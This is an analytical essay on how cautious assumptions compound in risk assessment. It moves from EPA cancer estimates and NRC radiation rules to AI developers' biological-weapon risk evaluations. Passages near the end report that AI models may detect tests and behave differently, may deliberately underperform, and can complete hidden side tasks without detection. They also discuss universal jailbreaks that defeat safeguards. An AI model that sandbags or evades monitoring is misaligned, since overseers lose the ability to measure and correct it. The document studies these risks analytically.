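Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to take caution out of the estimate altogether. Scientists would report several estimates of a risk and the probability that each is correct, and officials would base their decisions on the expected value. In one example, scientists see a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious estimate, which most agencies would have used, and nearly twice the most likely estimate.

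They thought this would correct misordered priorities and also make officials take the figures more seriously. Officials who learn that assessors always exaggerate may start to discount every estimate and rely more on what an industry can afford or on short-term political pressure.

Defenders of upper bounds often reply that people are risk-averse. Nichols and Zeckhauser agreed that many homeowners would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. But homeowners do this without persuading themselves that a fire is likely. Buying insurance also changes the outcome of a fire, because the family is reimbursed for its loss.

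Comparing upper bounds can lead someone to choose the riskier of two chemicals. Suppose chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Anyone who compares upper bounds will choose A. But B's expected risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half of A's. The possible outcomes are the same with either chemical, cancer or no cancer, so only the probability of cancer matters, and B is the safer choice.

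For a single person this is convincing, provided the 5% is right. At 10% the two chemicals would be equally dangerous, and above that A would be the better choice. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that nobody can judge these probabilities objectively at several critical steps, such as extrapolating to low doses, so agencies would have to rely on expert opinion. They called their approach a long-range goal. An expert would find it hard to defend 5% over 15%, so in a case like this the decision could depend on which experts the agency asked.

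Exposing a whole population to a chemical adds a further complication, because if the chemical is harmful, it is harmful to everybody at once. Suppose a million people will be exposed to whichever of two rival pesticides, A or B, stays on the market. A would cause about 100 cancers a year. B would probably cause none, but has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 a year. (Nichols and Zeckhauser print 10 and 100, a tenth of what their own risks imply, but the error doesn't change the comparison.) Some people would ban B to rule out the worst case, even though its expected toll is 50 cancers a year, half of A's.

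Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that 1,000 deaths in one incident are worse than 1,000 separate ones. Some observers had suggested that the loss grows with the square of the number killed, so preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people would be worth as much as preventing a million separate deaths. They argued that even someone who believes this should give more weight to the deaths without changing the probability estimate. They applied the same argument to the view that cancer is a worse way to die than a heart attack.

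### What a manager needs to know to choose a margin

McClellan and North also wanted value judgements left to managers, but for a different reason. They argued that if scientists provide one number based on cautious assumptions, the people who pick the assumptions have already made the policy. They accepted that EPA needs cautious defaults where data are missing, as long as it discloses them and managers can override them. A manager who overrode a default would have to present the decision as policy, not science, and explain it to the public.

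McClellan and North wanted a full distribution wherever the data allowed one, and called central estimates a helpful supplement to upper and lower bounds. Finkel instead described their approach as one where scientists give a single best estimate and managers add a margin of safety. His replies work better against anyone who does want that approach.

His first reply was that a manager cannot choose a sensible margin without knowing the plausible upper bound. Suppose two chemicals each have a best estimate of 1 in 100,000, and the manager allows a tenfold margin for both. If the upper bound is 3 in 100,000 for one and 1 in 1,000 for the other, the margin is about three times larger than necessary for the first and ten times too small for the second. Only the assessor has the information to tell them apart. This is a good argument for always reporting the upper bound, but it does not show that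 the upper bound should be the headline figure.

Finkel also pointed out that calculating a mean requires the upper bound. If a risk is either zero or some high value, depending on which theory is right, the mean is the high value times its probability. For perchloroethylene, where the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, even a 1% chance that the highest is right would make the mean at least 350 times the lowest. Nichols and Zeckhauser's method also requires the upper bound, so they and Finkel both opposed reporting only the most likely value.

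Finkel argued that the choice of data also brings value judgements into best estimates. A cancer test usually covers no more than four groups, the two sexes of two rodent species, and EPA took its potency figure from the most sensitive one. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to use all the results. Finkel compared this to drawing one more card in blackjack, which can ruin a good hand. If people resemble the most sensitive group, adding data from the other three makes the estimate less accurate.

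Pooling the data is not automatically more scientific, but under the expected-value approach, the expected potency is the average of the four groups' potencies if people are equally likely to resemble any of them. The highest of the four potencies can't be more than four times their average, so this default exaggerates the expected potency fourfold at most. It might not exaggerate at all, because people could be more sensitive than any of the rodents, as Finkel noted.

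The two sides never agreed on who should judge between rival models. McClellan and North wrote that scientists must weigh the plausibility of the alternatives but should not try to influence policy through their choice of defaults. Finkel called this a contradiction, because assessors who may not choose have to present every interpretation of every model and data set. Nichols and Zeckhauser had raised the same problem in 1986, warning that officials given only a huge range of estimates would have to make the scientific judgements themselves. They proposed attaching probabilities to the models and averaging the results. Finkel would consider such averages only for ranking risks.

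In practice the disagreement could be smaller than this suggests. Scientists had two conflicting theories about the potency of dioxin, and EPA tried to revise its estimate to a value between them. In 1989 its Science Advisory Board encouraged the agency to consider changing the standard, on grounds of policy and scientific uncertainty, but did not support changing the risk estimate. McClellan and North cited this advice with approval, and Finkel had reached much the same view. If EPA thought its estimate had a good chance of being too high, it could have relaxed the standard and defended that decision openly. The estimate would have stayed cautious, and the manager would have decided how much of that caution to accept.

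### What counts as a central estimate

In 2006 the Office of Management and Budget drafted a bulletin setting government-wide standards for risk assessment. It would have required agencies to give a range of plausible risks with a central estimate that should "neither understate nor overstate the risk". The National Academies' *Standards for Risk Assessment*, part of a 2007 review of the draft, agreed that a single figure can mislead, but criticized the vagueness of "central" and "plausible". The draft let an agency use the mean, a weighted combination of several estimates, or whatever figure it judged most representative. It also treated "central" and "expected" as synonyms, although only the mean is an expected value.

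When inputs multiply, the choice makes a large difference. In the earlier example of five equally spread lognormal inputs, the mean of the product is 3.3 times the median and 37 times the most likely value. An agency that called the most likely value "most representative" could understate the expected number of cancers by a factor of 37 and still claim to have followed the bulletin.

The reviewers added that even the mean can be the wrong figure. Public health agencies often aim to protect children, old people or the sick, and the average risk for the whole population does not show the risk to these groups. An official can deal with this openly by asking for the average risk within the vulnerable group. The reviewers were less hopeful about weighting competing models by expert opinion. Nichols and Zeckhauser had proposed something similar twenty years earlier, but the reviewers described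 it as a research programme rather than a set of methods that agencies could apply.

Some users prefer a single cautious number. Engineers who designed air systems for spacecraft told NASA they wanted one limit per chemical as a design target. NASA therefore sets limits it believes are protective and explains their uncertainties, but does not report central estimates or ranges.

Leaving caution to the decision only works if the people deciding are willing to see realistic estimates and use them well. NASA's history gives reason to doubt that managers always will. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, the agency considered setting numerical safety goals but decided against it, explaining that managers treat numbers as absolute however often analysts warn them. After the shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, it emerged that the agency had another reason, which was that the first estimates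 of the chance of a catastrophe were so high that publishing them would have threatened the whole space programme.

### Cautious screening first, distributions later

The 1994 report recommended a compromise in which assessors make a quick, cautious estimate for most chemicals and a detailed one only where the decision justifies it. McClellan and North described a more detailed analysis for chemicals with more data. A barely studied chemical might get a written summary. One with several animal tests would get an upper-bound potency and a crude, cautious exposure estimate. For the best-studied chemicals, assessors would combine several models and data sets into a distribution. Finkel also supported cautious screening.

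Compounding is useful in a screen because a chemical that looks harmless even with every input set high needs no further study. But it can also flag too many chemicals. Suppose the screen multiplies the five upper bounds from the earlier example, which overstates the mean 90-fold, and dismisses any chemical with an estimated risk below 1 in a million. It will flag every chemical whose mean risk is above 1 in 90 million, and most of the detailed assessments that follow could be wasted effort.

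Many of those assessments may never happen. EPA had limited money and at least 189 hazardous air pollutants to address, and McClellan and North expected some of the necessary research to take a decade or more. They knew of no major regulatory decision that had used full distributions for both potency and exposure. Until somebody does the detailed work, the screening figure is the only one available, and an official may well treat it as final. Comparing it with a realistic figure for a better-studied chemical would then put priorities in the wrong order, as Nichols and Zeckhauser feared.

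Detailed assessments also have drawbacks. McClellan and North warned that they are hard to explain to officials and the public. The budget office's draft bulletin required a distribution for important assessments "where feasible", and the 2007 reviewers worried that an agency might apply a stricter test of feasibility to studies whose results it disliked. The reviewers also thought that methods for analysing uncertainty had developed faster than anyone's ability to use them in decisions. As of 2026, EPA had not formally adopted probabilistic reference doses.

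The nuclear industry moved further and faster toward realistic risk estimates, though not smoothly. In the 1950s and 1960s, American analysts used cautious assumptions to calculate the consequences of extreme accidents. Designers kept making such accidents less likely, but the estimates hardly changed because the methods could not account for the improvements. This led to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first modern attempt to estimate the probabilities realistically. By 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had said it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable, although it valued the method. After the accident at Three Mile Island that year, two independent inquiries recommended using the method more.

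### The 2025 order on precautionary assumptions

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025, applies to federal agencies in general. According to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, it lets agencies rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only if the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant to the agency's action. Staff must also document uncertainties, including how these carry through a model, and be open about how likely their assumptions are.

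The disclosure rules are close to what Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted, and Finkel had asked for much of the same. The restriction on caution is harder to interpret, because people disagree about which assumptions are "overly" precautionary, and the exceptions are broad. The Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" arguably requires cautious assumptions, and an agency could call almost any assumption pertinent.

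The effect of the restriction also depends on whether officials apply it to each assumption or to the combination. In EPA's drinking-water equation, neither 2 litres a day nor 30 years at one address is highly unlikely. Even with all the inputs combined, slightly under 1 in 40 of Dawoud and Purucker's simulated residents exceeded the default exposure factor. But in the five-input example, each value has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low, while the product of all five has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being too low. An official who checked the five assumptions one by one could approve all of them and miss the compounding.

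Supporters and critics of the order have argued more about reproducibility and political control than about safety margins. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* quotes Marlo Lewis, a senior fellow there, who called the order a "sea-change in national policy". Barbati-Dajches (2025) called it a smoke screen for a political agenda in *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists. *When Certainty Becomes a Weapon*, from the newsletter cehnetwork, argued that agencies could use the order to set aside studies that are valid but uncertain. Doing so would not make their estimates neutral, because it would assign zero probability to harms that the expected-value approach would give a low probability.

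### Radiation rules in 2026

A second order of the same date directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider two long-standing parts of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. The other is the rule that reactor operators, hospitals and other users must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when doses are already below the legal limits. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order described both as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA without a public rulemaking. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it did so in January 2026 and adopted no direct replacement.

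The Commission's answer was a proposed rule, which it published on 15 July 2026, according to the American College of Radiology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* keeps the straight-line model, because the agency found no alternative with enough scientific support. The order had also asked it to consider fixed limits, below which no further precautions would be necessary. For cancer the Commission declined, because scientists have not established a safe dose. It cited an analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, while the law lets workers receive 5 rem a year. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a chest X-ray gives about a hundredth of one.)

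The proposal removes ALARA. Employers would instead have to take specific steps as doses rise, such as training workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitoring individual doses above 0.5 rem. The Commission would no longer expect them to keep reducing doses already below the limit.

The Commission described existing practice as a "layered precautionary approach", in which people assume that every small dose is harmful and then try to minimize small doses. This compounds caution by applying it first in the assumptions and again in the decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have removed the caution from the assumptions, whereas the Commission proposes to remove it from the decision.

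As written, ALARA already allows for cost. In 2021 the Commission rejected petitions to abolish it, explaining that the rule requires reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it said the problem was how people applied the rule. Operators could not tell when they had done enough, and many were spending far more to avoid a given dose than the Commission's guideline suggested.

That guideline is $5,200 per person-rem, according to Zhang. On the usual assumption that 10,000 person-rem cause about five fatal cancers, that is roughly $10 million per death prevented. An operator who stopped reducing doses when the cost exceeded that figure would be weighing costs against benefits much as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended, though with a cautious estimate of the benefits. The Commission could therefore have kept ALARA and made the figure binding. It replied that clarifying the principle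 would not solve the problem permanently. In its draft analysis, it estimated that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, which is small for a rule that affects every licensed user of radioactive material, although it did not quantify some benefits.

McDermott (2026) collected reactions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal to eliminate the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that plants would continue to keep doses low. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, said ALARA had given companies a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the Commission to improve the principle instead of dropping it, and said it had become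 a political target because people wrongly believe it ignores cost. In the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, a member of the International Commission on Radiological Protection also defended the principle, calling it a "sweet spot" that accounts for circumstances.

Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, saw merit in both keeping and removing ALARA. A worker who wears a respirator to avoid a low dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress that does more harm than the radiation. But she was concerned that the Commission would keep the 5-rem limit. The international commission recommends an average of 2 rem a year, and the American agency had earlier decided not to match it, partly because workers were already receiving less than that. ALARA was in force then, so removing it weakens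 the case for keeping the limit. The Commission expects doses to stay low anyway, because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive.

The proposal would also raise the level for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the edge of a nuclear site. If that person stayed for 70 years, the straight-line model would imply a fatal cancer risk of about 9 in 10,000, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at 10 millirem. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. The Commission answers that real people live farther away and would receive much less. That is a fair reason to raise the level, but it relies on the margin already in the scenario. If analysts later replaced the hypothetical neighbour with a real one and kept the 25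 millirem level, they would count that margin twice.

Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* that the Commission had still not finalized the rule by late August.

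## Which cautious assumptions AI risk assessments make

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected to applying caution in both the assumptions and the decision. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often do this when they judge whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon. They also have much less evidence than radiation regulators, who can study people exposed to known doses.

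Assessors start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could contribute to a harm. Here the system is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and the steps are that someone intends harm, gets the model's help despite its safeguards, gains real ability from that help, succeeds in practice and causes harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests some of these steps, makes assumptions about the rest and rates the overall risk in words such as "low" or "very low".

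Developers use safety frameworks to define which model abilities would call for stronger protection, and they publish test results for each new model in a system card. Governments test models too, and the UK's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Stage | What assessors tend to assume | Is it cautious? |
|---|---|---|
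| Someone intends harm | Such people exist and will ask a model for help | Yes |
| They get help despite safeguards | In ability tests, that no safeguards exist; in risk ratings, that lasting ways round them are rare | Yes in the tests, no in the ratings |
| They gain real ability | High test scores may mean real help | Yes, if the tests bring out everything the model can do |
| They succeed in practice | A lack of hands-on skill may not stop them | Yes |
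| They cause harm | The result could be a pandemic | Yes |

### Who would try, and whether safeguards would stop them

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic considered individuals and small groups with modest resources. It noted that terrorists had used chemical and biological weapons before, but rarely and with limited casualties. It did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack, but reasoned that a biological attack could be so destructive that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are few. This is the kind of argument Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted, but without numbers. When the company decides whether a model needs safeguards, it in effect sets the probability of an attempt at 1.

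There is a little evidence about intent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended, and developers have worried more about novices than about scientists.

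Developers test a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable is for the public and blocks some requests in biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. Anthropic uses Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability. Testing this way assumes that an attacker gets past every safeguard. That assumption is sensible for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but far too pessimistic for estimating the risk once they are running.

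Anthropic relied on less cautious assumptions when it rated that remaining risk. It expected that a weapon would take months to make and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. To get those answers, the non-expert would need a universal jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards across a whole subject. The jailbreak would also have to work without making the model's answers much worse. Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 1 day in every 5 to 10. By February 2026, it knew of no such day since it had introduced its new filters in May 2025. It also paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for each universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers were active in an average month. Fixing the jailbreaks they found took longer than Anthropic had hoped.

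Anthropic admitted that it could not be confident that people would need sustained help. If somebody could get a usable plan in one session, a brief failure of the filters would matter much more. Assuming that sustained help is necessary therefore lowers the estimated risk, and nobody has published a direct test of that assumption.

The British government's announcement of AISI's findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Risk did not necessarily fall 40-fold as a result, because the need for several hours of expert work might stop most novices but hardly delay a determined group.

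Filters also stop harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%. It kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can heal or harm. If the company was right to make that change, around six in seven of the original blocks did more harm than good. Anthropic kept more of its safety margin for hacking, and told users that Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". Users can at least see this kind of margin and complain about it.

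### When a danger "cannot be ruled out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, which include filters that monitor conversations about biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. The company's framework required these protections for any model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor in tests and the company could no longer rule it out. Similarly, in July OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

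One of Anthropic's experiments shows how such a rule works. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside specialists graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The ratio of the two scores measures uplift, the extra success a person has at a harmful task because of AI help. The ratio was 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

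Opus 4's central estimate fell short of the threshold. But a score of 70% would have reached it, and the error range extends to 76%, which would be a ratio of about 3. An assessor using the best estimate would conclude that the model did not need the safeguards, while one using the upper bound would conclude that it might. EPA takes the second approach when it uses an upper confidence limit on cancer potency. The planning score is also a generous measure of an attacker's ability, because every participant's plan contained critical failures.

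The rule saves effort, but it gives Anthropic little reason to check whether its first decision, to protect Opus 4, was overcautious. McClellan and North would have recognized this drawback. In 2025 the company said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards and might remove them. In February 2026 it still had "significant uncertainty" about the model's risk. By then it was protecting every model that automated tests showed to be at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserving the expensive planning trial for weaker models. Whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards may no longer matter, because later models are so much more capable.

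By September 2026, Anthropic was applying two thresholds. A model counted as CB-1 if it could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and as CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 classifies the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

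Anthropic has treated doubt differently at the two thresholds. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, it had called the same judgment much less clear than for earlier models and said that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In 2025, this sort of doubt had been enough to trigger the lower threshold. At the upper threshold, where the weapons could be worse, the company kept to its judgment that the model fell short.

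The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the upper threshold also changed, from models that could "significantly help" with novel weapons to those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said that its models might already provide significant uplift but did not meet the new wording, so they might well have met the old one. The old wording was vague and may have needed rewriting. The change also has less practical effect than it appears to, because Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.

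Some outsiders think the process is not cautious enough. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent examination of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out how much the finding depends on tests run by hand. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it identifies dates from May 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that earlier model under Level 3 protections, but wrote that the process behind it was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next model.

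### Test scores and the worst case

Many of the tests are exams. On one set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 22% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%. Anthropic warned that it is hard to estimate from such scores how much a model would help someone through a months-long project. It does not know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and its tests use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones. Treating a high score as a sign of danger is cautious if a lack of skills the exam doesn't test would hold people back, but not if the exam leaves out some way a model helps.

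OpenAI came closest to testing a deliberate worst case when it assessed gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. Gpt-oss is open-weight, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and train it further, and OpenAI cannot take it back. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the model as an attacker might. They trained one version, with access to web browsing, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. Both did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the results and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached that level.

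The National Research Council and Finkel supported this kind of cautious screening for chemicals. If even a worst-case version of a model is not dangerous enough, nobody needs to estimate how many people would misuse it. Assuming that attackers could train the model as well as OpenAI did was also cautious, since few could have matched its advanced methods in 2025. That assumption will become less cautious with time, because the model stays public while everyone's methods improve.

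OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, it found another open model that scored about the same or only slightly lower. This comparison is a fair measure of what one release adds, but it isn't cautious, because every developer can pass by pointing to the others' models while small increases from successive releases add up to a large one.

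### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical success. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and worked alone on five laboratory tasks chosen to stand in for dangerous work. The staff who graded the results did not know which group each sample came from.

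The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no significant advantage from using models, but it could not exclude a large one. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a rate of 1.6% to 17% with them.

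Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% to 63%. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after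 seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The central pooled estimate of uplift is 1.4, but an assessor who treated uplift as the EPA treats cancer potency would use the upper limit of 2.6, which is nearly twice as high. That increase is slightly smaller than the two- or threefold increase that usually came from using the upper confidence limit for cancer potency.

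Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants in the trial would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how often novices succeed and how much the models help, so their figure for the AI group was about five times the observed rate. Chance could account for part of the gap, since the observed rate rests on four people, but even the top of its confidence interval is only about 13%. The forecasters were giving their best guesses, so in Finkel's terms this was misestimation, not prudence. An assessor who added a safety margin to their forecasts would have been adding caution to an overestimate. Not every error overstated novices' success, though, since growing cells was much easier for beginners than the researchers had expected.

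The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to find materials, and did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. But the trial may understate what models can do. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used the models more did no better on the cell task, so more practice might not have helped.

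Hong and colleagues concluded that high scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory, and that policy discussions had relied mainly on theoretical projections. Their conclusions give some support to the view that the precautions of 2025 went too far. But the researchers also warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users were both improving. Anthropic alone has since released several stronger generations of models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped pay for the trial. The group was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

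### How much harm would follow

For the final stage, Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could start a pandemic, citing estimates that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Earlier chemical and biological attacks killed few people by comparison, so this is a severe scenario rather than a high percentile of past attacks. Like EPA's assumption that somebody would build houses on an empty waste site, it can determine the whole result, and no experiment can check it.

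The company attributed only part of the damage in such a scenario to AI. The model's share would depend on its uplift, meaning how much it added to what the attacker could have done without it. The company considered chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe of that size, because an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to notice.

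### Assumptions that are not cautious

Testing a model without safeguards gives an upper bound on its ability only if the testers draw out its best performance. Anthropic's planning trial lasted two days, whereas its threat model assumes months of help. Hong and colleagues let people choose how to work with general-purpose models, and noted that a newer system specialized in biology makes significantly fewer errors in some of the relevant work. If testers miss part of what a model can do, the upper confidence limit on their result may still understate its ability, because the limit covers only random variation within the test.

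A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In February 2026, Anthropic noted that its earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had especially often voiced suspicions that it was being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed. Oversight outside tests may not make up for this. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

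A model's awareness of being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. It matters less for tests of biological knowledge, unless the model deliberately underperforms. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, says AISI found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but had no evidence as of its December 2025 report that any did so spontaneously. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring had caught no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. That result is less reassuring because Anthropic also reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

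Some threats are missing from the threat model. Anthropic leaves out a few knowingly. Its security is meant to stop most thieves from stealing a model, but not governments or sophisticated insiders. It overlooked another threat. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological filters did not run for the contractors who rate and test its models, The Next Web reported, citing the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted anyone to the problem. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a less sophisticated attacker.

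The February report had not considered contractors. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made similar unknown problems more likely. No amount of caution about jailbreaks could have covered people who did not need one. Similarly, a high estimate of how much water people drink does not account for the solvent they inhale in the shower.

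The lapse did provide some evidence about intent. Anthropic used a model to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If none of the 50,000 people was trying to build a weapon, the true rate in a population like theirs is probably below about 1 in 17,000. At that upper limit, 100 million users would still include about 6,000 such people. But contractors are not typical users, and few of them can have known that the filters were off.

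## Whether cautious AI assumptions compound in the same way

In a threat model, each stage has to succeed before the next one matters. The probability of harm is therefore the probability of the first stage, times the probability of the second if the first has happened, and so on. If each of five stages has a probability of 0.3, the product is 0.24%. An assessor who cautiously doubles every stage to 0.6 gets 7.8%, which is 32 times higher, the same factor as in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example. (Figures below without a named source are illustrations or original calculations.)

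However, the compounding is limited because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Raising each of the five stage probabilities again, from 0.6 to 0.9, gives 59%, only 7.6 times higher. A cautious value can overstate a stage's probability by at most a factor of 1 divided by the true probability, so a stage that usually succeeds cannot be overstated by much.

Treating a rare stage as certain can greatly overstate the risk, and in AI threat models the rare stage is often the attempt. If the true chance of an attempt is 1 in 100 a year, a developer who treats it as certain overstates the risk 100-fold, while doubling the probabilities of five other stages would overstate it 32-fold. Many threat models also multiply by the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which are not capped at 1 as probabilities are.

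### Stages that rise together and routes left out

One capable AI system can raise the probability of several stages at once, which weakens compounding just as correlated inputs do in a chemical assessment. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models treat their inputs as independent, but that "this assumption is rarely justified". For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

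Suppose a new system is equally likely to be weak, with a probability of 0.3 at each of the five stages, or strong, with a probability of 0.9 at each. The average probability at each stage is 0.6, and multiplying the five averages gives 7.8%. But the stages are either all low or all high, so the expected risk is the average of 0.24% and 59%, or about 30%. The cautious estimate of 59% is therefore only twice the expected risk, while the estimate from multiplying averages is almost four times too low.

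Threat models can also understate the total risk by leaving out routes to harm, even if they exaggerate the risk of every scenario they include. If three independent routes each have a 7.8% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 22%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only a few scenarios. That may be good enough for comparing safeguards, but they think setting a danger threshold may require upper bounds.

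### When one alarm is enough

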